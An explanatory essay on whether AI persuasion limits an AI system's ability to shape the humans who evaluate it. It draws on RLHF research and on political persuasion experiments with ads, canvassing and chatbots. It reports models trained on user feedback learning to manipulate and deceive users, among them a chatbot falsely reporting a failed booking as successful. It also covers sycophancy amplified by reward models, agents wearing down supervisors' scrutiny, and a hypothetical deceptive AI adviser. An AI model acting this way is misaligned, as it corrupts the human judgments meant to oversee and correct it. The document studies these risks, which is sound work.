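# How Far and How Long AI Persuasion Moves People, and Whether That Limits an AI System's Power to Shape Its Evaluators

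## What would it mean for an AI system to shape the people who evaluate it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to write by predicting text. People then rate the models' answers, choose between pairs of answers, or approve and reject their work, and developers use these judgments to change how the models behave. An *evaluator* is anyone whose judgment of a system's output is used to train, correct or approve the system. Evaluators include contractors paid by the hour to compare answers and users who click a thumbs-up button. The *feedback signal* is the record of their judgments.

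Researchers have found that conversations with the same models can change people's political opinions and their belief in conspiracy theories. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human judgment to control AI systems, because a system that benefits from approval might win it by changing its evaluators' opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit them. One optimistic reply is that people's opinions shift little and soon shift back, which limits the danger.

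### How human judgments train a model

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning adjusts a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Answers to questions have no built-in reward, so developers construct one from human preferences.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early, simple example of the routine. Models wrote short summaries of Reddit posts, and raters compared summaries of the same post and marked the better one. The researchers then trained a second model, the *reward model*, on these labels. Given a post and a summary, it returns a higher score the more likely raters are to prefer that summary. Finally, the researchers trained the writing model to produce summaries with high scores. The improved model can then write new summaries for raters to compare, and the cycle repeats.

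Developers use a reward model largely because human labels are expensive and training requires an enormous number of scores. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the reward model predicts the human verdict, so developers go back to people less often. They usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. In practice, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers repeat the steps or run them side by side. Here, *optimizer* means whatever is under pressure to score well, whether that is the training process or the system it produces.

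The loop depends on the label, a record that one person preferred one text to another on one occasion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, stress that such a label measures quality only indirectly. It also reflects the rater's condition at the time.

### Proxies, and the reply that people keep correcting them

The developer wants good answers but measures approval, so approval is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for good answers. Goodhart's law, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) summarizes it, is that optimizing a proxy can lead away from the intended goal. The gap that opens between proxy and goal under hard optimization is called *Goodhart divergence*.

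*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a service that recommends posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of these four quantities can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers can measure only revenue and engagement, and tell the system to maximize those. It can reach at most about 7.1 of each, with nothing left for the other two. The measured total rises from 10 to 14.1, while the real total falls from 20 to 14.1. The paper also proves that when trade-offs get steadily worse and at least one omitted quantity can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves people worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large margin.

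But developers rarely leave a proxy fixed. They watch what the system does and collect new labels when something goes wrong. One could argue that a proxy people keep correcting cannot drift far from what they want. The same paper gives this argument a formal basis. If people can revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time specifying the quantities they care most about at that point, every period of optimization can leave them better off. The guarantee assumes that the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. It also assumes that the system preserves people's ability to adjust the proxy.

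In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a small language model through four rounds of RLHF with fresh labels in each. After one round, hard optimization drove the true score below zero, even though the reward model had been built to track it. When the researchers pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted each round from the original model, the true score stayed positive and the gap between it and the reward model's score narrowed. The gains shrank after the third round, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth.

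That result supports the reply, but with a large reservation. The "human" labels came from a fixed model with 7 billion parameters that stood in for human raters, so nothing the trained system wrote could change the rater's standards. The experiment shows that repeated correction works when the corrector's standards can't change. It doesn't test whether human correctors' standards stay fixed, which is the point in dispute.

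### When the optimizer also acts on the correctors

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that people's preferences are fixed. In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob initially hates this material and scores it at minus 100. Exposure makes him a believer, after which he scores it at plus 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, each given from his point of view at that moment, takes the loss once and gets the gain at every later step. From the third step onward, it gets a higher total by converting him than by leaving him alone.

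Asking Bob again does not help, because once he has changed, he will sincerely report that he wants more of the same, and a reward model retrained on his new answers will score it highly. Carroll and colleagues see a related pressure in ordinary RLHF. Raters judge a response after reading it, so training can favor whatever gets them to choose it, including flattering them, sounding authoritative and leaving out awkward facts.

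Bob is a toy, of course. The example shows what a certain objective rewards and leaves open how easily real people convert.

A system can learn to influence its evaluators without intending to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes intent from incentive, which exists whenever influencing people raises the reward the system receives in training. A model's answers vary partly by chance. Those that happen to sway raters earn higher scores, and training makes similar answers more common. This can happen even if the system has no understanding of how raters think.

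Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe this selection with an exact formula. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false. In the idealized case, training turns the old probability of each answer into a new one by the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the optimization and ∝ means "in proportion to". An invented case shows how quickly this works. Let one answer in a hundred be of a kind that sways the rater, and let such answers score 2 points above the rest. With β at 1, their share grows to about 7 percent. With β at 3, it is about 80 percent. The rule contains no term for intention, and the small initial share offers little protection.

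Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took questions in which a user voices a mistaken belief and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. Selecting high-scoring answers made agreement more frequent on those questions and rarer on the rest, so optimization amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward model already favors.

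Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed such selection during training. They took a model that its developer had already trained for safety and optimized it for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model found new behavior only through random sampling, yet within a few rounds it learned to manipulate and deceive. In one setting, it did so even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, and it treated the others normally. The study establishes that exploitable feedback is enough for a model to learn to exploit it. But another language model played the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic, so the results cannot show how exploitable people are.

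In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicted changes in belief. They had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change belief most. Openly available models changed human participants' beliefs more with this selection step than without it. Developers of ordinary chatbots would not select for persuasion, but they use a similar method to select for approval.

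### The optimistic argument

If the optimizer can act on its correctors, constant correction is a safeguard only to the extent that the correctors resist or recover. The optimistic argument says that they do. It can be set out in four steps:

1. What an AI system writes moves human judgment only a little.
2. The movement fades.
3. Later corrections come from judgment that has recovered.
4. So the optimizer cannot carry its correctors along with it.

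In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) provides material for the first two steps by describing a scenario in which people soon develop immunity to better advertising. The argument requires that people return to their earlier views after being fooled, but they need not be perfectly rational or even hard to fool on a given occasion.

The first two premises are claims about people in general, and persuasion experiments bear on them directly, but premise 3 depends on how evaluation work is organized, because people need time to recover from persuasion. Someone who reads an AI's argument in March and votes in November has months to recover. A rater who compares answers all day has a few seconds between reading and judging, and at most a few minutes before the next output arrives. Premise 3 may therefore be false for this rater even if premise 2 is right about how political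 persuasion fades.

Dismissing an effect as "only a little" also assumes that small errors average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that collecting more labels averages out distortions in raters' judgment if they are independent and scatter evenly around a stable preference, but not if they persistently lean one way. Their paper is about stress and distress among raters, and it proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so it gives no evidence that such one-sided distortions are common. The statistical point still applies to persuasion. If a system nudges every rater slightly in its own favor, averaging their labels won't remove the error.

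### Three things that "shaping evaluators" can mean

How much the argument protects us depends on the kind of shaping. The mildest kind is *label bias*, in which an output causes an error in one recorded judgment of that output. Williams and colleagues give a clear example. A simulated user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. The chatbot learned to report success, which earned it positive feedback. The false report does not change the user's values or standards. A real traveler would withdraw their approval on reaching the airport, but by then the positive feedback would already be in the training data.

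*Lasting evaluator change* goes further, because the evaluator's beliefs or standards shift, stay shifted, and affect judgments of other outputs. Bob is the extreme case. A more ordinary case would be a rater who reads confident, fluent answers for months and comes to treat confidence as a sign of quality. That rater would then mark down a hesitant but correct answer from any model. The optimistic argument is strongest against this kind of change, because premises 1 and 2, if true, rule it out.

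Finally, a system might change *the rules or the choice of evaluators*, meaning the instructions raters follow, how deeply they check, or who gets to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop of this sort for AI agents, which carry out long tasks while a person supervises. A tired supervisor approves plans quickly when they read smoothly. If training counts these approvals as success, the system drifts toward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weakens supervision further. The supervisor may end up evaluating less without changing their opinion on any substantive question.

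The choice of evaluator can matter just as much. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the answers, because that person may believe a mistaken claim in the prompt. If they are right, switching from independent raters to users' own feedback would change the training signal even if nobody had been persuaded of anything. Decisions about evaluation can also outlast the persuasion that led to them. A manager who drops a stage of review after being convinced by an AI-written report may have doubts a week later, but the decision stays in force until somebody reverses it.

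### How experiments measure persuasion

Almost all the evidence on premises 1 and 2 comes from experiments with the same basic design. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants first rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards they rated the statement again.

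The change in one person's rating is a poor measure of persuasion, because people answer slightly differently when asked twice and may change their rating just from thinking about the subject. Researchers therefore add a control group, whose members usually have a conversation too, but on a harmless topic. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used recycling and artificial sweeteners, among others. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement at the end. If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the result is a *percentage-point shift* of 8. Ratings from before the conversation help correct for where people started.

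An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move. Effects that differ between people are called *heterogeneous*. The second pattern would be more useful to an optimizer that can learn whom to target.

Studies also use different scales. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) recorded agreement on five-point scales and gave the control group an unrelated video or a blank page. To compare such results, researchers often divide the effect by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. But in a group that mostly agrees to begin with, the standard deviation is small, so the same shift in points converts to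 a larger effect.

To measure fading, researchers contact both groups again after weeks or months and repeat the question. The *retention share* is the part of the immediate effect that remains. If the effect is 8 points on the day and 3 points a month later, the retention share is 3/8, or about 38 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar share in their 2025 study, where 36 to 42 percent of the effect of conversations with the model GPT-4o remained after one month. A higher share doesn't always mean a larger remaining effect, because 40 percent of a large effect can exceed all of a small one. The share also depends on who comes back for the second survey.

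A follow-up a month after the conversation helps show whether an AI system could change its evaluators lastingly. The rating taken right after the conversation is a closer analogue for label bias, because that is also when raters record their verdicts.

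## Why expect human judgment to be hard to move?

The belief that opinions shift little and soon shift back predates chatbots. Much of the evidence for it comes from election campaigns, which spend heavily on changing minds and which researchers can study with experiments. The claim that people are hard to persuade could refer to mass messages such as advertisements and leaflets, to a skilled person arguing with them one to one, or to a system that adjusts its messages according to how they respond. The evidence that people resist persuasion is strong for mass messages, mixed for conversation, and thinnest for systems that learn from their audience. A system trained on evaluators' judgments belongs to this last group.

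### Advertising and campaign contact

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine of their own. Real campaigns chose the voters and wrote the messages, which reached people by mail, by phone, on television, online or at the door. Contact within two months of a general election changed support for a candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, and the data were consistent with effects from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that campaigns win over about one in 800 of the voters they contact, and their most generous estimate is one in 175.

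Voters were randomly chosen for contact, so an opponent's reply would have reached the contacted and uncontacted groups alike. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out therefore cannot explain this result. Kalla and Broockman argue that voters have heard the main arguments by the last weeks of a campaign, and that the candidates' party labels settle the choice for most of them. Contact had a larger average effect, 3.2 points, in votes on ballot measures, where no party label appears. This suggests that resistance depends on the question as well as the person, and a rater comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject has no party label to rely on.

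Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested whether such small averages hide effects that vary. In each of 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they randomly assigned people in a national sample to watch campaign advertisements or a car insurance commercial, then asked about the candidates. Their 59 experiments covered 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 percent of the scale's length. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

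Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. One of four statistical tests for uneven effects detected more variation than chance would explain. The paper's *Errata* correct several figures but don't change that count or the conclusions.

Television advertising can have a sizable effect that disappears within a week. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign for governor of Texas. The researchers randomized when the advertising began in 18 media markets and how much of it ran on television. Pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day and called back a month after the television campaign ended. According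 to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the television ads ran. The ads' effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points, a retention share of about zero.

Kalla and Broockman found similar fading. Contact made more than two months before a general election moved voters by about 2 points in surveys taken immediately afterwards. In the few studies that measured support later, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

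Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how fast the effect of political advertising fades. In the 2000 presidential race, half of the effect disappeared within about four days, although a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, half was gone in one or two days. Hill and colleagues explain why most of the effect fades quickly but some persists by describing two ways people form opinions. Most people, when asked, form a view from whatever they remember, so the effect of a message fades along with their memory of it. Others update a running judgment as each message arrives, and that judgment can outlast their memory of the message.

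This evidence supports the optimistic argument's premise that persuasion fades, but the same study contains two reasons for caution. Advertising shown just before election day affected actual votes, even though most of its influence would have vanished within a week or two. Hill and colleagues also argue that a continuous flow of messages can sustain a short-lived effect, and a person who rates one system's answers every working day receives such a flow.

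### Conversations at the door

Kalla and Broockman ran nine new experiments with a national canvassing organization during elections in 2015 and 2016. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained where the candidates stood on it. Nearly all the experiments found no effect on which candidate people supported on election day, even though a canvasser, unlike an advertisement, can respond to objections. Poor canvassing alone doesn't explain this, because the same organization had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary. Fatigue from repeated canvassing doesn't explain it either, since the vast majority of voters had no other persuasive visit.

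Kalla and Broockman had themselves reported an exception in 2016, in a study of conversations in Miami meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people. They recruited 1,825 voters for what appeared to be an unrelated series of surveys. They then randomly assigned each voter to a visit from a canvasser who would talk about either transgender people or, in the control group, recycling. The 501 people who came to the door received follow-up surveys for three months.

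Canvassers talked with voters about transgender people for around ten minutes. They asked voters to explain their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Afterwards, these voters rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly than the control group did on a survey scale called a feeling thermometer. By comparison, Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

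The greater acceptance lasted at least three months among both Democrats and Republicans. Six weeks after the visits, the researchers showed both groups an advertisement opposing a law against discrimination. Support for the law fell in both groups, but people who had had the conversation still supported it more, by about 0.4 points on a scale from −3 to 3. By the last survey, only the conversation's effect remained. The experiment cannot show which part of the conversation made the change last.

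Written arguments can also have lasting effects. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that op-eds moved readers' views on their subjects by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 8 percent of the scale's length, and that the shift lasted at least a month. Like the Miami conversations, the op-eds concerned an issue rather than a choice between a Democrat and a Republican, and they gave people reasons to think about. A chatbot conversation about a policy or a disputed fact is more like these than like a campaign commercial, so the rapid fading of television advertising's effects is a poor guide to how long the conversation's effects will last.

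### Why people might be good at resisting

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a general explanation of why mass persuasion fails in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), a book against the idea that people are gullible. He summarized its case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. He argues that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to ignore one another. Because humans instead rely on communication for almost everything, he concludes that they must have ways of telling helpful messages from harmful ones.

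The most basic way people judge a claim is to compare it with what they already believe. When the two conflict, they tend to reject the claim unless they hear a good argument for it or trust the person making it. That trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has a reason to share it. Even a brother's advice to fold is worthless when he is your opponent at poker. Advertising and propaganda usually fail because they leave little time for argument and come from people with an obvious interest in being believed.

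Mercier's account allows for people to change their minds. In one kind of experiment, participants estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and then see another person's estimate. On average, they move about a third of the way toward it. People also give up strong but mistaken intuitions about logic puzzles when someone shows them why they are wrong. Mercier thinks that people today more often make the mistake of rejecting true information than of accepting false information.

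Mercier thinks tiredness makes people less willing to change their minds, but a tired supervisor could still approve a plan with little scrutiny.

This account is less reassuring about AI systems than about advertising, because an AI system has two advantages that mass messages lack. It can answer objections for as long as a person raises them, and someone who has had months of good help from it has some reason to trust it. Mercier also says people are less vigilant about beliefs that have no consequences for them, and a rater who marks the wrong answer as better rarely faces consequences for it.

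Mercier does not expect AI to make public debate much worse, but admits to knowing little about language models.

### Two views of AI persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state a specific version of the optimistic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that humans already perform some tasks about as well as anything could, because the remaining errors come from chance. They expect this to be true of persuasion, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

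Self-interest is crucial to the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that in many tests of AI persuasion participants have nothing to lose, because researchers only ask whether they believe a claim after talking to the system. Other tests involve a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Neither kind of test shows that an AI system could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their prediction needs to be more precise, since human persuaders run out of patience and it is unclear how much to allow for that. Experiments such as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) have since compared AI with skilled human persuaders.

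Limiting the prediction to self-interest makes it easier to believe but less relevant to ordinary raters. A contractor who chooses the worse of two answers loses nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor discount tests in which participants have nothing to lose, but those tests resemble the contractor's job fairly closely. Even if their prediction is entirely correct, a system could still easily win undeserved approval. The prediction is more reassuring when evaluators have something to lose, as when an auditor's reputation depends on finding faults.

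*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, challenges the optimistic view more directly. In its scenario, the AI system is an adviser that has usually been right, so believing it is normally sensible. This differs from how people tend to picture AI persuasion, as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. The system falsely tells a politician that a longtime human aide is disloyal. A think tank report and messages from constituents seem to confirm this, but the system has shaped them too. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the system provides the weakest it can find.

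The scenario also responds to the objection that people are stubborn. People do resist beliefs they have reasons to avoid, but here most of the incentives favor belief. The adviser is useful, colleagues rely on it, and a politician who checks everything will be slower than rivals who don't. Mercier's two safeguards, checking the argument and checking the source, would both have to work against a source with an excellent record. The essay offers no experimental evidence that this would happen, and it assumes a highly capable system that is trying to deceive people and has few safeguards. It acknowledges that competing AI systems might expose each other's falsehoods, although they might also collude.

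According to the essay, most people would probably be open to somewhat outlandish claims from an AI, like the aide's betrayal, but not to the claim that 1 + 1 = 3.

A related argument is that even slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough to cause serious harm, because software can repeat a small advantage far more often than a person can. In Miami, 56 canvassers held a few hundred conversations, whereas a popular chatbot holds millions. J-PAL calculates that a 5-point shift in an electorate the size of Texas's, with 14 million people, means 700,000 persuaded voters. A 1-point shift would still mean 140,000. This matters for the possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor leave open, since an AI system that argued no better than a trained human but never tired could still have a large total effect. The argument is weaker for elections, where opponents can use the same tools and might cancel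 much of the advantage. A rater judging a model's answers hears from no opponent unless the developer arranges it.

### Persuasion that learns from responses

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains why human judgment might be easier to move for a system that learns from people's responses. Trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaign that wants a person's vote can try many messages and use more of the ones that work. Helping that person work out which candidate would be better for the country is much harder to improve this way, because no one can quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano worries that machine learning will widen this gap, so that careful human reasoning gradually loses influence to methods refined by trial and error.

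Campaigns have tried a crude version of this, with some success. The canvassing organization that worked with Kalla and Broockman ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on those groups, which stayed persuadable until election day. According to a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, this targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. That is a large gain compared with the usual estimate of about one vote per 800 contacts. But the method is expensive, and it identified persuadable groups in only some elections.

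The organization learned which people to talk to. RLHF also adjusts the content of the answers, using far more judgments than a canvassing experiment can collect. Most of the studies that show resistance to persuasion tested messages that had not been refined in this way, so they provide little evidence about how people would respond to refined ones.

An AI system that learns from people's responses need not become manipulative. If Mercier is right that people are persuaded mainly by good arguments and by sources that have earned their trust, a system trained on their approval would mostly learn to argue well and be reliable. The danger arises when people approve of a response for reasons other than its quality.

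## How far does one conversation with an AI move political opinions?

A short conversation with a chatbot moves Americans' preferences between presidential candidates by a few points on a 100-point scale, a small shift, but larger than an advertisement produces. On less familiar questions, chatbots have moved opinions by 10 points or more, and they have outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers.

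### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump) about two months before the 2024 vote. Each was then randomly matched with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversation lasted three rounds of messages and that the chatbot was told to stay respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and, according to *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), that it would try to persuade them.

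Afterwards, the people who had talked to the Harris chatbot stood 2.9 points closer to Harris than those who had talked to the Trump chatbot. This experiment had no neutral control group, so the 2.9 points combine one chatbot's pull toward Harris with the other's pull toward Trump. People who initially opposed a chatbot's candidate moved more than people who already agreed with the chatbot. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of video advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect".

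Effects were larger in experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). Lin and colleagues' tables show that the roughly 10 points Waldron describes as a shift among opposition voters is again a gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots. Each chatbot moved people about half that far from where they started. Canadians shifted 4.6 points toward the Liberal leader Mark Carney or 5.2 toward the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, and Poles shifted 5.2 points toward either of their two main candidates. The 5-point figure is therefore the right one to compare with experiments that use a neutral control group.

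People's stated voting intentions changed too, though this doesn't show how they later voted. Canadians who had talked to the Carney chatbot were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Carney than those who had talked to the Poilievre chatbot. The corresponding gap for Harris in the United States was 3.1 points.

The American chatbots also tried to influence turnout. They raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, but their attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect. Although the conversations changed views of a candidate, the two groups of Americans did not differ afterwards in how warmly they felt toward either party.

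### Why the American effect was smaller

Rand's explanation, in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, is that Americans already knew a lot about Harris and Trump. Both had been in public life for years, and the long American campaign gives voters plenty of information, whereas a Canadian campaign begins shortly before the vote. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying arguments and factual claims, and each new one makes less difference to someone who has already heard many.

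The comparison between countries can't prove this, because the elections also differed in their candidates, timing and party systems. Better support comes from a fourth experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which about 500 people in the United States discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The measure involved no famous candidates and had no obvious party answer. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot in favor ended 14.8 points closer to a yes vote than strong opponents in a control group. Strong supporters moved 5.6 points the other way. Among people with less extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended 22.7 points closer to a yes vote than those who talked to one arguing against it, nearly eight times the gap between the Harris and Trump groups.

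So the small presidential effect is due more to the nature of presidential elections than to Americans being hard to persuade. The three Massachusetts groups had only 99 to 209 members each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference from the presidential result is too large to be explained by chance. The effect did not detectably extend to opinions about legalizing cannabis, which the researchers also measured.

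This pattern matches the older finding that campaign contact sways voters more on ballot measures than in general elections. It also makes the presidential result a poor guide to how far an AI can move evaluators, because someone judging an answer about tax law or a piece of unfamiliar code has usually heard few of the arguments on either side.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Early AI systems persuaded people about as well as humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier experiments, in which Huang and Wang found AI no more persuasive than humans on average. That average depends on which systems and people the experiments compared, so it can't show how a recent model would fare against the best human persuaders.

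Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied how far one conversation with an AI moves political opinions, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. Three of the experiments concerned opinions on ten British policy questions. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

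The researchers recruited increasingly skilled persuaders for the human side. They started with 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. Next came roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The researchers then hired 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament and four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the top performer could win £1,000. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

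The table gives the percentage-point shift that each group produced compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

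The debaters moved people's opinions almost twice as far as ordinary participants did, so skill helps. But the AI systems moved opinions about 13 points, further than any group of humans did. The AI systems led on all ten policy questions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to help the human debaters catch up with the AI. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their results improved by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

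Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, because group averages could hide a few exceptional people who matched the AI. The best individual, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. But the AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that its advantage comes from how much it can write rather than from special rhetorical skill.

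These were text conversations between strangers, where writing quickly is an advantage and no one can draw on an existing relationship. The result may not hold for a doctor writing to a patient or for two friends writing to each other. The researchers also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. But evaluators of chatbots mostly read text, and that text comes from the kind of system that was more persuasive in these conversations.

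### AI against campaign advertisements

Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the research on campaign contact, has since worked with Zhongren Chen and Quan Le to test how well chatbots persuade people. An earlier study by their team found no significant difference in persuasive effect between an older Claude model and human messages. Their newer paper, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that more recent models were more persuasive than advertisements.

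In August 2025, 12,988 people took part in the first of two experiments. Some watched a 30-to-60-second video of an advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the same proposal with one of four chatbots, and a placebo group watched something unrelated. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

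On a second question, whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, the chatbots increased opposition by 13.6 points. The comparison with advertising is weaker here because a fault in the survey replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead estimated an advertisement's effect at 5.9 points by taking the result from their earlier study and adjusting it for differences between the two groups of participants.

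The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people and had each chatbot argue against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side of a question than for the conservative side. But participants were not randomly assigned their views, so this may reflect differences between the two audiences rather than anything about the models.

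The advertisement, a video of a minute or less, produced a shift of 13.5 points, far more than the 0.7 points by which presidential advertisements changed voting intentions in the study by Coppock and colleagues. Much of the gap between the tiny effects reported for advertising and the 20-point effects reported for chatbots therefore comes from what question researchers asked, how soon they asked it, and in what form. On the same question, the chatbot moved people about 7 points more than the advertisement did.

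Even that advantage may simply be due to the AI saying more. In the first experiment, a typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns and contained 614 words from the AI, far more than an advocate can say in a short video. The experiment shows what a campaign would gain by replacing an advertisement with a conversation, provided that people agree to have one, but it can't show that a chatbot is more persuasive per minute.

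### What an average shift means for one person

When average agreement shifts by 10 points, the number of people who change sides depends on where they started, so it isn't necessarily one in ten. Suppose a conversation added exactly 10 points to everyone's agreement with a policy. Someone who began at 20 would end at 30 and still oppose it. Someone at 45 would end at 55 and now favor it, while someone at 80 would agree more strongly. Only people who started just below the middle of the scale would change sides.

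Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among participants who initially opposed the position they were about to hear, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it. For the various groups of human persuaders, the figure was between 24 and 34 percent. The 48 percent includes mild opponents who needed only a small push and some people who would have given a different answer the second time anyway. The 16.5-point difference between AI and human persuaders is firmer evidence because both groups included such people.

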